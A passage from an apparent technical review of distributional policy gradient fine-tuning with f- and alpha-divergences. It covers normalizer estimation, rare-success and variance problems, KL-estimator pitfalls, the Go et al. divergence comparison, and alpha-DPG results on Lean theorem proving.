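When the model answers prompts, each prompt has its own Z, and a run may visit each prompt only a few times. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z from the four responses they have just sampled for the prompt. They found no clear advantage in estimating each Z in advance from 128 base-model samples. For nearly 10,000 training problems, the advance estimates take about 1.25 million extra responses, roughly twelve times as many as the training run uses.

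Estimating Z from n responses caps the ratio u at n, because the average is always at least 1/n of the largest term. For example, if the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, the exact u for a correct answer is 100 at the start of training. But if one response in a group of four is correct, the estimate of Z is 0.25 and u comes out as 4.

Only about 4% of groups contain a correct answer to this problem. With forward KL and the exact Z, the large ratio would make up for this, so the hard problem would count as much as an easy one on average. With the four-response estimate, the hard problem gets about 4% of that weight. This estimate reduces noise but undoes much of the original objective's equal weighting of prompts.

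### Rare successes

The policy can learn to produce a passing response only after it has sampled one. Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 to include one of four words, with the following frequencies in the base model's texts:

| Word | Average draws per appearance | Expected appearances in a batch of 258 | Expected appearances in a batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 1,000 | 0.26 | 2.0 |
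| "restaurant" | 1,700 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| "amusing" | 17,000 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| "Wikileaks" | 125,000 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

They list a batch size of 258 for these tasks. At that size, the base model would produce "Wikileaks" in about one batch in 480. With 2,048 samples per batch, it would do so in one batch in 61. Khalifa and colleagues needed roughly 48 hours to draw a million samples from GPT-2. At that speed, generating the first sample that contains "Wikileaks" would take about six hours on average.

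If every response in a batch fails the filter, they all have u = 0 and the same pseudo-reward. Subtracting the batch average leaves zero, so the policy doesn't change. With forward KL and its exact baseline of 1, every failing response gets a weight of −1. The resulting update makes the sampled responses slightly less probable and is almost entirely noise. A tilted target doesn't help at the start either, because all the failing responses have the same reward.

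The problem eases once the word begins to appear. If the policy produces it in one of every 1,000 samples, a batch of 2,048 contains about two examples, and that number grows as the rate rises.

Prompts make this worse because each one gets only a few samples. In the run by Kruszewski and colleagues, each problem came up about three times and got about 12 responses in total. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 12 attempts is about 11%.

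When a rare condition combines several easier ones, training can add them in stages. Suppose a text must contain two words that appear independently, each in one text in 1,000. Only one text in a million contains both, but after training on the first word alone, the policy would produce the pair about once in 1,000 texts. Khalifa and colleagues show that adding constraints one at a time leads to the same final target as imposing them together. They expect that starting from the partly trained policy would speed up training, but did not test this.

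### The spread of the pseudo-rewards

Suppose a filter passes one response in 1,000. At the start of training, a passing response has u = 1,000 and a failing one has u = 0. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the pseudo-reward over the policy's samples.

| Divergence | Passing response | Failing response | Gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 31.6 |
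| α = 0.5 | 61.2 | −2 | 63.2 | 2.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 6.22 | −0.69 | 6.91 | 0.22 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.03 |

Forward KL looks a thousand times noisier than total variation, but at this first step the difference is only one of scale. The pseudo-reward takes just two values, so subtracting its average leaves

gap × ( b(x) − Z )

where b(x) is 1 for a passing response and 0 for a failing one. Every divergence therefore gives the same update multiplied by a different constant. The signal grows by the same factor as the noise.

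Go and colleagues plot the spread of the pseudo-rewards and suggest that it explains why forward KL did worse in their experiments. The raw spread overstates the difference, especially since they used the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant barely changes the steps.

The divergences differ substantially in relative noise once the policy has moved and passing responses no longer share the same ratio u. Suppose the policy passes half the time, but a group of passing responses that makes up 10% of the target appears in only 0.1% of the policy's samples. This group has u = 100, while the other passing responses have u ≈ 1.8. The rare group accounts for 92% of the variance of the pseudo-reward under forward KL, 6% under Jensen–Shannon and 0.1% under total variation.

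In this example, about three out of four batches of 258 responses contain none from the rare group. The others produce a very large forward-KL update because responses from that group have a large weight. The same weight would restore the group to its proper share, so limiting it to reduce the noise also weakens the correction.

### Long responses

The ratio u compares the probabilities of whole responses, so it contains a product of per-token ratios. If the policy gives every token 1% less probability than the base model does, a 40-token response becomes about a third less probable, and a 1,024-token response, the longest allowed in the runs by Kruszewski and colleagues, becomes about 30,000 times less probable.

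Random differences also accumulate. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the whole ratio has a standard deviation of 0.63 for 40 tokens and 3.2 for 1,024 tokens. Forward KL weights samples in proportion to these ratios, so a 40-token sample is worth about two-thirds of an exact sample from the target. At 1,024 tokens, it takes about 28,000 weighted samples to match one exact sample. Real token ratios are not independent, but the noise still tends to grow quickly with length.

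Rounding errors add up in the same way, so the software that generates responses and the software that computes gradients can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Kruszewski and colleagues trained in the 16-bit float16 format, following earlier work that recommends it for reducing this mismatch.

### Remedies and their costs

**Larger batches** reduce noise without changing the objective, but the standard error falls only with the square root of the batch size. Going from 258 to 2,048 samples takes about eight times as much computation and reduces the noise by a factor of 2.8. Go and colleagues found that larger batches helped forward KL on the "amazing" task, but forward KL still did worse than the other divergences at a batch size of 2,048.

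**Baselines** add almost no computation. In the same set of tests, a baseline improved training with all four divergences, most of all with reverse KL. With β = 0.1 and a word that appears once in 1,000 texts, Z is about 23, so almost every sampled text starts with a reverse-KL pseudo-reward of about −4.1. Without a baseline, each update makes nearly everything in the batch less probable. Subtracting the average pseudo-reward gives texts without the word a weight of about −0.01 and texts with it a weight of about 10.

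For forward KL, Go and colleagues used the exact baseline of 1. For the other divergences, they used a moving average that keeps 99% of its old value at each update, so it reflects roughly the last hundred updates. The leave-one-out baseline of Kruszewski and colleagues adapts to each prompt, but with four responses it averages only three numbers, so it is noisy too.

**Clipping** limits the largest weights. Kruszewski and colleagues drop the constant factor 1/(1−α) from the α-divergence pseudo-reward and cap the rest at 10:

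min( u^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

The cap applies when u exceeds 11 for forward KL, 24 for α = 0.25, 121 for α = 0.5 and about 14,600 for α = 0.75. It therefore matters mainly for low α, and they report that training with α of 0.5 or less was unstable without it. But a clipped update no longer follows the gradient of the chosen divergence. Clipping reduces the weight of the responses that the policy most underproduces, which are the ones low α is supposed to protect.

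It is unclear how often the cap applied in their main runs. If Z is estimated only from the same four responses, u is at most 4, which is below the threshold for every α. The cap can take effect when Z is estimated from a separate sample, such as the 128 base-model responses, or when the policy changes between sampling and updating.

**A floor on Z** avoids division by zero. Kruszewski and colleagues set it at 0.0001. If all four responses to a problem fail, they get equal pseudo-rewards, and the baseline reduces the update to zero. The floor also shrinks the updates for any problem whose true Z is below 0.0001.

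**Sampling from an older policy**, as in the original 2019 method, keeps the sampling distribution fixed for a while. Khalifa and colleagues start with the base model as the frozen policy q. After each round they estimate the forward KL from the target to the current policy and to q, and they replace q if the current policy is closer. This test doesn't depend on an accurate Z, because

KL(p||q) − KL(p||π) = (1/Z) × E_q[ (P(x)/q(x)) × log( π(x)/q(x) ) ]

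and only the sign matters. In their detailed algorithm, however, the test reuses the samples that have just trained the current policy, which favours replacing q.

They compared this scheme with sampling from the base model throughout training, using the words "US" (in about one in 100 texts), "Paris" (one in 1,000) and "Vampire" (one in 10,000). Replacing q made training converge much faster, especially for rarer words. With a fixed q, "Vampire" still appears in only about one in 10,000 samples at the end of training, however good the policy has become. Using total variation instead of KL to decide whether to replace q worked about equally well.

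The frozen policy takes about 14 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers. Kruszewski and colleagues chose clipping to avoid storing it. Sampling from the frozen policy q also suits forward KL better than the other divergences, because it requires an extra factor π(x)/q(x). This factor cancels the policy's probability in the forward-KL weight but leaves a second whole-response ratio in the other weights.

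### KL estimates that give the wrong gradient

Reward maximization with a KL penalty has a pitfall of its own. Programs estimate KL(π||a) from samples, usually with one of two formulas. Writing v for a(x)/π(x), these are

K1 = −log v and K3 = v − 1 − log v

Both estimators are correct on average, and K3 usually varies less. A program can put either one in the reward, where it acts as a constant that multiplies ∇log π(x), or in the loss, where the software differentiates it. The full gradient has two parts, and each placement computes only one of them.

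*A Comedy of Estimators* compares the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 | Loss | Wrong, similar to that of KL(a‖π) | Stable, but with lower scores |

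For whole responses, using K3 in the reward gives the gradient of KL(π||a) minus the gradient of KL(a||π). These gradients nearly cancel while the policy is close to the base model. When the policy is further away, the second term can push it to drop responses that the base model produces, which may explain the collapse.

GRPO popularized using K3 in the loss. Tang and Munos show that, for whole responses, this gives the gradient of KL(a||π), so training converges to the optimum for that penalty rather than to the tilted target. They also show that a third estimate, (log v)²/2, gives the correct gradient in the loss even though the estimate itself is biased.

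The practical effect depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a weak penalty, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence. When they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, a target much further from the starting policy, K3 in the loss made little progress on the intended divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss even in ordinary training. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher with K1 in the reward on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions unlike its training data.

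Many programs also compute the penalty token by token. Differentiating these terms separately misses the effect of an early token on the divergence of later ones, even if the formula for each token is right. Tang and Munos found that the gradient for the whole response reduced the divergence faster. They made this gradient less noisy by weighting each token only by the log-ratios from that token onward. This works for reverse KL because its pseudo-reward is a sum over tokens, which isn't true of the other divergences here.

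Testing on a small example with a known answer can catch these mistakes before a large run. In the four-response example, the average forward-KL update at the start of training should match the exact values given earlier.

### Diagnosing a failing run

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Z is zero or undefined, and the policy doesn't change | No sampled response has passed the filter | Larger batches, a floor on Z, or adding conditions in stages |
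| Occasional very large updates | Forward KL or low α gives a rare response a huge weight | Larger batches, clipping, or a divergence with milder weights |
| The estimate of Z stays low, then jumps | The policy rarely produces part of the target | Check Z against fresh base-model samples and look for collapse |
| Nearly every sampled response becomes less probable | There is no baseline, or it lags behind the average | Subtract a current average of the pseudo-rewards |
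| Updates become noisier as responses get longer | Small differences between token probabilities multiply | Shorter responses, clipping, and matching numerical precision |
| Passing responses stay rare in the samples although the policy has improved | Samples still come from the original base model | Replace the sampling policy when the current one is closer to the target |
| Updates stay noisy close to the target | Total variation still gives weights of 0.5 and −0.5 | Switch to a smooth divergence |
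| The divergence rises steadily from the start | The update has the wrong sign | Compare the update with the exact one in a small example |
| A KL penalty has no effect, or training collapses | The program uses a KL estimate in the wrong place | Put K1 in the reward as a constant |

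## The 2023 comparison of four divergences

Go and colleagues tested f-DPG with forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon on thirteen tasks. Within each task, they changed only the divergence and kept the target, starting model and training settings the same. The models are tiny by current standards. Most runs fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to write texts of at most 40 tokens.

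### Tasks and measurements

| Task | Starting model | Type of target | Longest response (tokens) | Batch size | Training rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | GPT-2 | Tilted | 40 | 2,048 | 1,000 |
| Required word (four words) | GPT-2 | Filtered | 40 | 258 | 5,000 |
| Required word (the same four) | GPT-2 | Tilted | 40 | 258 | 5,000 |
| Biographies: half women, all about science | GPT-2 trained on biographies | Moment-constrained | 40 | 258 | 1,000 |
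| Regard for Muslims and Christians | GPT-2 | Moment-constrained | 40 | 2,048 | 1,000 |
| Factual news summaries | T5-small | Filtered, per article | 128 | 258 | 2,000 |
| Python functions that compile | GPT-Neo-125M | Filtered, per prompt | 128 | 258 | 2,000 |

Reverse KL is infinite for a filtered target, so it is missing from the filtered word tasks, the summaries and the code.

The main metrics are the four divergences between policy and target, the policy's KL divergence from the base model, its entropy, the spread of the pseudo-rewards in a batch, and an alignment score. The alignment score is the policy's average on the feature the target is supposed to change, such as the share of texts that contain the required word. For the sentiment and word tasks, Go and colleagues add three measures of the text. Self-BLEU-5 measures how many short word sequences the sampled texts share, so a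 higher value means less variety. Distinct-1 falls when a single text repeats its own words. Perplexity measures how hard it is for a separate model, DistilGPT-2, to predict the text, and people usually read a low value as a sign of fluency.

Most of these targets have no direct sampler. Go and colleagues estimated the divergences from the policy's own samples by importance sampling. For forward KL, the formula is

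KL(p||π) = (1/Z) × E_π[ (P(x)/π(x)) log( P(x)/π(x) ) ] − log Z

A response that the policy never produces adds nothing to this estimate, however common it is under the target. In the four-response example with the filtered target (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a policy that gives response 2 in 99.9% of samples and splits the rest three to one between responses 3 and 4 has a true forward KL of about 2.1. But 77% of batches of 258 samples contain only response 2, and each of those gives an estimate of about zero, even with the exact Z. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticizes f-DPG's evaluation because such estimates can miss regions of the target that the policy rarely samples.

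Go and colleagues tuned the training settings for the forward-KL version and then used those settings for all four divergences. They did this to favor forward KL, the older method, which they hoped to improve on.

### Sentiment

The sentiment target uses the reward r(x) = log φ(x), where φ(x) is the probability of positive sentiment according to a classifier. One would learn this reward from a person who chooses among several texts with probability proportional to φ. With β = 0.1, the weight exp(r(x)/β) equals φ(x)¹⁰. A text that scores 0.99 keeps 90% of its base-model weight, one that scores 0.9 keeps 35%, and one that scores 0.5 keeps only 0.1%. The target therefore acts almost like a filter that keeps only texts the classifier is nearly certain are positive.

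Training with reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it failed to minimize the other three divergences. Training with any of the other three objectives reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. The next table gives the text measures and, in brackets, the spreads that Go and colleagues report. They do not say what the spreads are taken over.

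| Training objective | Entropy | Self-BLEU-5 | Distinct-1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 (9.6) | 0.62 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.01) | 58.9 (7.5) |
| Total variation | 157.6 (8.9) | 0.65 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.01) | 59.5 (5.3) |
| Jensen–Shannon | 158.0 (8.6) | 0.64 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.01) | 59.7 (6.2) |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 (8.0) | 0.70 (0.01) | 0.87 (0.01) | 53.2 (4.1) |

The difference in Self-BLEU-5 between reverse KL and the others is several times the spread, so the reverse-KL policy's texts do resemble each other more. Distinct-1 barely changes, so the repetition is between texts rather than within them. The differences in entropy and perplexity are about as large as the spreads. Go and colleagues conclude that the reverse-KL policy captured only part of the target and wrote somewhat better individual texts.

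The policy should lose some variety, because the target is less varied than GPT-2. Go and colleagues mark higher entropy as better, but they do not report the target's entropy or Self-BLEU, so readers cannot tell from the table how much variety the policy should have kept. Reverse KL's failure on the other three divergences is better evidence that it lost too much.

The more varied policies were not close to the target either. In Go and colleagues' plot, the total variation distances range from roughly 0.5 to 0.7, so some of the variety probably came from texts that the target practically rules out. The printed samples support this, although there are only six per objective. All six from the reverse-KL policy have a sentiment score of 1.00, and several read like advertising. Three of the six from the Jensen–Shannon policy score 0.06 or less, and a score of 0.06 reduces a text's weight in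 the target by a factor of more than a trillion.

### Required words

The eight word tasks combine four words ("amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" and "Wikileaks") with two kinds of target. The filtered target allows only texts that contain the word, and the tilted target gives those texts a reward of 1. Before training, each word appears in about one text in 2,400, averaged over the four.

| Training objective | Texts with the word | Self-BLEU-5 | Distinct-1 | Perplexity |
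|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.45 (0.09) | 0.66 (0.02) | 0.96 (0.00) | 90.6 (11.7) |
| Total variation | 0.60 (0.12) | 0.67 (0.01) | 0.96 (0.01) | 80.5 (8.8) |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.66 (0.14) | 0.67 (0.01) | 0.95 (0.01) | 79.5 (8.8) |
| Reverse KL | 0.60 (0.20) | 0.66 (0.02) | 0.95 (0.01) | 79.5 (7.8) |

All four objectives brought the policy closer to the target on every divergence that applies. Training with forward KL gave the worst result on each of them, including forward KL itself, but still raised the success rate about a thousandfold.

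The differences between the other three are not large relative to the spreads. Jensen–Shannon is 0.06 above reverse KL, with spreads of 0.14 and 0.20. Forward KL is 0.21 below Jensen–Shannon, which is more than either spread. Its lower success rate was not offset by better diversity or fluency, since its Self-BLEU-5 is about the same as the others' and its perplexity is higher. Reverse KL again tended towards lower entropy, but the sampled texts showed no significant difference in variety.

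The tilted targets contain the word in fewer than 100% of texts, so a higher success rate is not always better for them. Go and colleagues state β only for the sentiment task, where it is 0.1. If they used the same value here, the target for "amazing" would contain the word in 96% of texts, but the target for "Wikileaks" would contain it in only 15%. The average over the four words would be 65%, almost exactly the rate Jensen–Shannon reached. The reverse-KL row of the table must come from the tilted targets, but it isn't clear whether the other rows also include results for the filtered targets, for which the correct rate is 100%.

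The reported frequency of "Wikileaks" also differs between papers. Go and colleagues give 8 in a million, while Khalifa and colleagues give 8 in 100,000 for GPT-2's output. The tilted targets would average 77% with the higher figure. With the lower figure, the base model would use the word in only about ten texts over 5,000 rounds.

### Gender balance in biographies

In the biography task, half of the texts should have more female than male pronouns, and every text should contain a word from a list of science terms. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) uses the same biography model and reports that 7.5% of the model's texts are about women, 1.8% are about scientists and 0.14% are about women scientists. Khalifa and colleagues had trained a forward-KL policy for this target, and 28.8% of its texts were about women and 74.7% were about scientists.

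All three newer objectives beat forward KL, and reverse KL did best. It came closer to meeting the requirement that every text be about science, though its texts were apparently somewhat less diverse. Go and colleagues plot these results but don't give the final percentages.

Reverse KL is finite here because a large finite coefficient only approximates the strict science requirement, so texts without a science word still have a small probability.

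The pseudo-rewards may explain why reverse KL did well on the science requirement. Suppose the policy has reached the percentages reported by Khalifa and colleagues, the target has 99% science and 50% women, and the two features are independent. Under reverse KL, the pseudo-reward is then 3.5 higher for a text with a science word than for one without, but only 0.9 higher for a text about a woman than for one about a man. Under forward KL, the average differences are 1.3 and 1.0. Reverse KL therefore concentrates the training signal much more on removing the remaining texts without a science word.

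Forward KL is also noisy early in training. Texts about women scientists make up half of the target distribution but only 0.14% of the starting model's output, so each one has a forward-KL pseudo-reward of about 357. Only 30% of batches of 258 texts contain at least one such text. Reverse KL gives the same text a pseudo-reward of log 357 ≈ 5.9.

### Regard for religious groups

"Regard" is a classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for how favourably a text portrays a group. Texts that GPT-2 wrote from a prompt about Muslims had an average regard of 0.385, compared with 0.568 for Christians, a ratio of 0.677. In the target distribution, the average for Muslims is 0.568. After training, the ratio was 0.801 on average, so training closed about 38% of the gap. If the score for Christians stayed the same, the score for Muslims rose to about 0.455.

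Total variation did clearly badly only on this task. GPT-2 starts close to this target, with total variation distances below about 0.2 in the plot, so most responses have a ratio u = p(x)/π(x) close to 1. Total variation still gives these responses a pseudo-reward of 0.5 or −0.5, so the many whose probabilities are already almost right contribute as much to the update as the few that need a large correction. Go and colleagues found that the pseudo-rewards varied widely and that training converged to a worse policy, even with the larger batch of 2,048.

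### Summaries and code

The last two tasks come from *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021), which extended the forward-KL method to models that answer prompts. In the summarization task, the model is T5-small, a text-to-text model from Google, the prompts are CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the filter is the named-entity check described earlier.

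Every objective tested produced summaries that contained more entities matching the article and shared more words with human-written summaries. Jensen–Shannon brought the policy closer to the target than forward KL did.

The check compares only names, so it is a weak test of truth. One printed summary that passes, from the total-variation policy, begins "Floyd Mayweather is fighting for Manny Pacquiao in a series", although the article is about a boxing match between the two men. A better fit to this target removes invented names but can still leave false statements about real people.

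The code experiment uses GPT-Neo-125M, an open model in the style of GPT-3. Each prompt is the first line of a Python function, with its name and arguments, and the response passes if Python can run the resulting definition without an error. Passing shows that the function is valid Python, but not that it does what its name suggests. Korbak and colleagues report that before training, only 40% of GPT-Neo's functions compile, and the functions average four violations of PEP 8, Python's style guide. f-DPG raised the share that compile and also reduced style violations, although the target did not include style. Jensen–Shannon again converged better than forward KL.

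In the code experiment, success is common from the start. At a pass rate of 40%, a correct function has a forward-KL pseudo-reward of only 2.5, compared with thousands for the rarest words. Rare successes therefore can't fully explain why forward KL fell behind, although some prompts may have had much lower pass rates. The longer responses may also have contributed, since small differences between token probabilities add up over 128 tokens.

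### Why forward KL did badly even by its own measure

Go and colleagues found that one or a few objectives did best on every divergence they measured, apart from a few cases such as reverse KL on sentiment. They had expected each objective to do best on its own divergence. No policy in a family can have a lower forward KL than the policy that minimizes it, so if training on another objective gives a lower forward KL, the cause must lie in the training or the measurement.

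Measurement error is possible, because an estimate from the policy's own samples can flatter a policy that misses part of the target. However, the success rates in the word tasks come from simply counting texts, and they also favour the other objectives. For a filtered target, they even imply a minimum forward KL. If V is the policy's pass rate and π_V is its distribution over passing texts, then

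KL(p||π) = −log V + KL(p||π_V)

A pass rate of 0.45 gives a forward KL of at least 0.80, while a pass rate of 0.66 gives at least 0.42. For forward-KL training to reach the same total, the part of its forward KL that comes from mismatched proportions among the passing texts would have to be 0.38 lower.

The separate test mentioned earlier supports the view that training is mainly responsible. Go and colleagues trained a film-review version of GPT-2 to match the original, a target that the policy family contains. They repeated the test with three random seeds and trained for 8,000 rounds.

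Training with reverse KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon progressed quickly and steadily. Training with forward KL slowly reduced three of the divergences from the target but increased total variation, and its pseudo-rewards again varied widely. The policy could represent the target, so limited capacity can't explain the difference. With reverse KL, entropy fell early but recovered, whereas in the sentiment task it stayed low.

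The same target also shows that forward KL is not inherently hard to minimize, because the other model could be trained on GPT-2's samples in the ordinary supervised way, without importance weights. f-DPG instead samples from the film-review model, which rarely writes text that GPT-2 considers much more probable than it does, and gives that text a very large weight. The poor result therefore applies to forward KL estimated from the policy's samples. Larger batches reduced the gap in the "amazing" task but did not close it.

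Go and colleagues also checked whether matching GPT-2's distribution restored its other abilities. They gave the trained models news articles followed by "TL;DR:", a prompt that leads GPT-2 to write a summary. The further training on film reviews had damaged this ability, and f-DPG largely restored it, even though the training used neither the articles nor the summaries.

This test also offered a chance to check the divergence estimates, because one could use samples from GPT-2 to measure forward KL directly, including on texts that the policy never writes. Go and colleagues describe only importance-sampling estimates.

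### Larger models

To test the effect of size, Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The sentiment score rose steadily with size for every objective, and the objectives ranked in broadly the same order on both sentiment and entropy. A larger model did not make up for a poorly chosen divergence. Go and colleagues take the smooth trend as a sign that the findings will hold for even larger models.

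That is a long extrapolation from one task and a thirteenfold range of sizes. The sentiment score is also an incomplete measure of fit. Each size of GPT-2 is a different base model with a different target, so a higher score could reflect a more positive target or a closer match to the target. The size comparison plots sentiment and entropy but not the divergences, which would separate the two explanations.

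### Is Jensen–Shannon a good default?

In their abstract, Go and colleagues say that no objective is universally optimal, but that Jensen–Shannon balances alignment and diversity well. Their main evidence is a plot of alignment score against entropy for four groups of tasks: sentiment, filtered word targets, tilted word targets and biographies. In each group, Jensen–Shannon lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other objective gave both a higher alignment score and a higher entropy.

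It is easy to be on the frontier, because each plot compares only three or four policies, and the ones with the highest alignment and the highest entropy are on it automatically, barring ties. Go and colleagues describe reverse KL and forward KL as these two extremes, so both would usually be on the frontier too. GPT-2 before fine-tuning could also qualify, because it has high entropy, even though its alignment score is the lowest. Some of forward KL's apparent diversity may also come from the base model, since a policy that has learned slowly is still close to it. Jensen–Shannon's place on the frontier means that no competitor beat it on both measures, but it doesn't show how close the policy came to the target.

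The evidence is stronger for preferring Jensen–Shannon to forward KL than for preferring it to reverse KL or total variation. Jensen–Shannon beat forward KL on the required words, biographies, summaries and code, and in the test with the reachable target, even though the shared settings were chosen for forward KL. The results are weaker evidence for ranking the other three divergences, because a learning rate that suits forward KL may suit one of them better than another. Reverse KL did best on biographies, and the three were within each other's spreads on the required words. Total variation did clearly worse only when the policy started near the target.

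For a small model with small batches and samples from the current policy, Jensen–Shannon is a reasonable first choice. Unlike reverse KL, it works with filtered targets, and it avoids forward KL's huge weights and total variation's noise near the target. But its advantage may disappear with better estimates or separate tuning for each divergence. When Xun and colleagues scored Jensen–Shannon and forward KL against exact samples in 2026, Jensen–Shannon had no clear lead.

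## Correct answers as the target: α-DPG on formal proofs

Many reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Kruszewski et al. (ICLR 2026) use the checker as a filter, so each problem has its own filtered target. They fit the policy to this target using f-DPG with α-divergences, and call the method α-DPG.

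The main test is theorem proving in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. If a model writes 256 attempts at a theorem, only one has to be correct, because Lean can check every attempt. Variety is therefore useful, since the only correct proof of a hard theorem may be one the model rarely writes.

### From forward KL to plain reward maximization

α-DPG uses the clipped pseudo-reward given earlier, min( u^(1−α) − 1, 10 ), where u = p(x)/π(x). At α = 0 it equals u − 1 below the cap, which is the forward-KL pseudo-reward with its baseline.

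When α is just below 1, the exponent is close to zero, so any positive number raised to it is close to 1, while zero stays zero. Every correct answer then gets a pseudo-reward of about 0 and every incorrect one gets −1. Adding 1 to each gives the checker's rewards, so the update becomes REINFORCE.

The next table shows u^(1−α) for two correct proofs of the same theorem, one that the policy produces with a quarter of its target probability and one that it produces with twice its target probability. The table omits the −1, which the baseline removes.

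| α | Too rare (u = 4) | Too common (u = 0.5) | Incorrect (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.83 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0 |

At α = 0.999, the policy has almost no incentive to correct the proportions of the two proofs.

The α-divergence also approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1, which is consistent with this. With the constant factor 1/(1−α) restored, an incorrect proof gets −1,000 at α = 0.999, while a correct one gets between −7 and 7 as long as u lies between 1/1,000 and 1,000. The values for correct proofs are close to log u, as in reverse KL, but the penalty for incorrect proofs is much larger.

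At the other end of the range, forward KL with samples from the base model amounts to supervised training on the correct ones, as noted earlier. This common recipe is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Writing E_a for the average over the base model's samples, the exact forward-KL update is

(1/Z) × E_a[ b(x) ∇log π(x) ]

With one problem, 1/Z only changes the step size, but with several it also changes how much each problem counts. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem in 50% of attempts and a hard one in 5%. A hundred samples of each give 50 correct answers to the easy problem and 5 to the hard one. Forward KL weights each correct answer by 2 for the easy problem and 20 for the hard one, so both problems count equally. Training on the pooled answers without weights would give the easy problem ten times as much influence.

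Kruszewski and colleagues add that a model can overfit to a fixed set of answers, which is less of a risk when training keeps drawing new ones.

### Invalid output and fit among valid outputs

An appendix to the paper proves the split used earlier, which separates the α-divergence into a leakage penalty for invalid output and a measure of fit among valid outputs. As before, V is the policy's pass rate and π_V is its distribution over passing responses. A passing response has π(x) = Vπ_V(x), and failing responses drop out of the sum because p(x) = 0. So

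Σ π(x)^α p(x)^(1−α) = V^α × Σ π_V(x)^α p(x)^(1−α)

Putting this into the formula for the α-divergence gives the two parts.

The split shows how much variety the policy can give up for a higher pass rate. Suppose one policy passes half the time and produces correct proofs in the same proportions as the target. A second policy writes the same proof every time it succeeds, and that proof has a probability of 1% under the target.

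At α = 0.25, the varied policy has a divergence of 0.85. The repetitive policy has a divergence of 5.16 even if it never fails, so no pass rate can make up for the missing proofs. At α = 0.999, the varied policy has a divergence of about 500. The repetitive policy has a lower divergence, about 493, with a pass rate of only 51%, so one extra percentage point in pass rate outweighs the loss of every other proof.

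Lowering β in KL-penalized training leads to the same preference, as Dymetman notes, but by changing the target instead of the divergence.

### The set-up in Lean

The base model is DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on examples to write Lean proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues took about 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook dataset and set aside 200 for testing. Each run had 200 training steps, with 512 sampled proofs per step. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the last block of code in the response.

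They compared α-DPG with seven other methods:

- GRPO in an unbiased form called Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the group's standard deviation. It had no KL penalty.
- The same method with a strong KL penalty, β = 0.1.
- Rank-biased GRPO, which gives extra credit to correct answers that the policy considers unlikely. He, Fried and Welleck proposed it in 2025.
- Pass@k training, which rewards a group of answers for containing at least one correct one.
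- RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group.
- ReMax, which compares each reward with that of the policy's greedy answer.
- GPG, a simplified policy gradient without GRPO's clipped objective.

Every method used 512 proofs per step, but rank-biased GRPO and pass@k training used 32 proofs for each of 16 problems, while the others used 4 for each of 128. In 200 steps, the first two methods therefore covered at most 3,200 problems, fewer than the training set contained. Pass@k training also used half the learning rate of the other methods and barely changed the model, so its result may reflect too little training.

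To measure pass@k, Kruszewski and colleagues drew n = 256 proofs per test problem and counted the correct ones, c. The estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k of the sampled proofs, chosen at random, are all wrong. For k = 1 the estimate is c/n. For k = 256 it is 1 if any proof was correct and 0 otherwise, so pass@256 is simply the share of problems that the model solved at least once. With 200 test problems, each one is worth half a percentage point.

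### Precision and coverage

Kruszewski and colleagues measure precision with pass@1 and coverage with pass@256. In the next table, "lost" counts problems that the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts and the trained model never did. "Gained" counts the reverse. Rows are sorted by pass@1.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | | |
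| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 2 | 4 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 | – | – |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 4 | 7 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3 | 7 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 6 | 6 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 4 | 4 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 5 | 4 |
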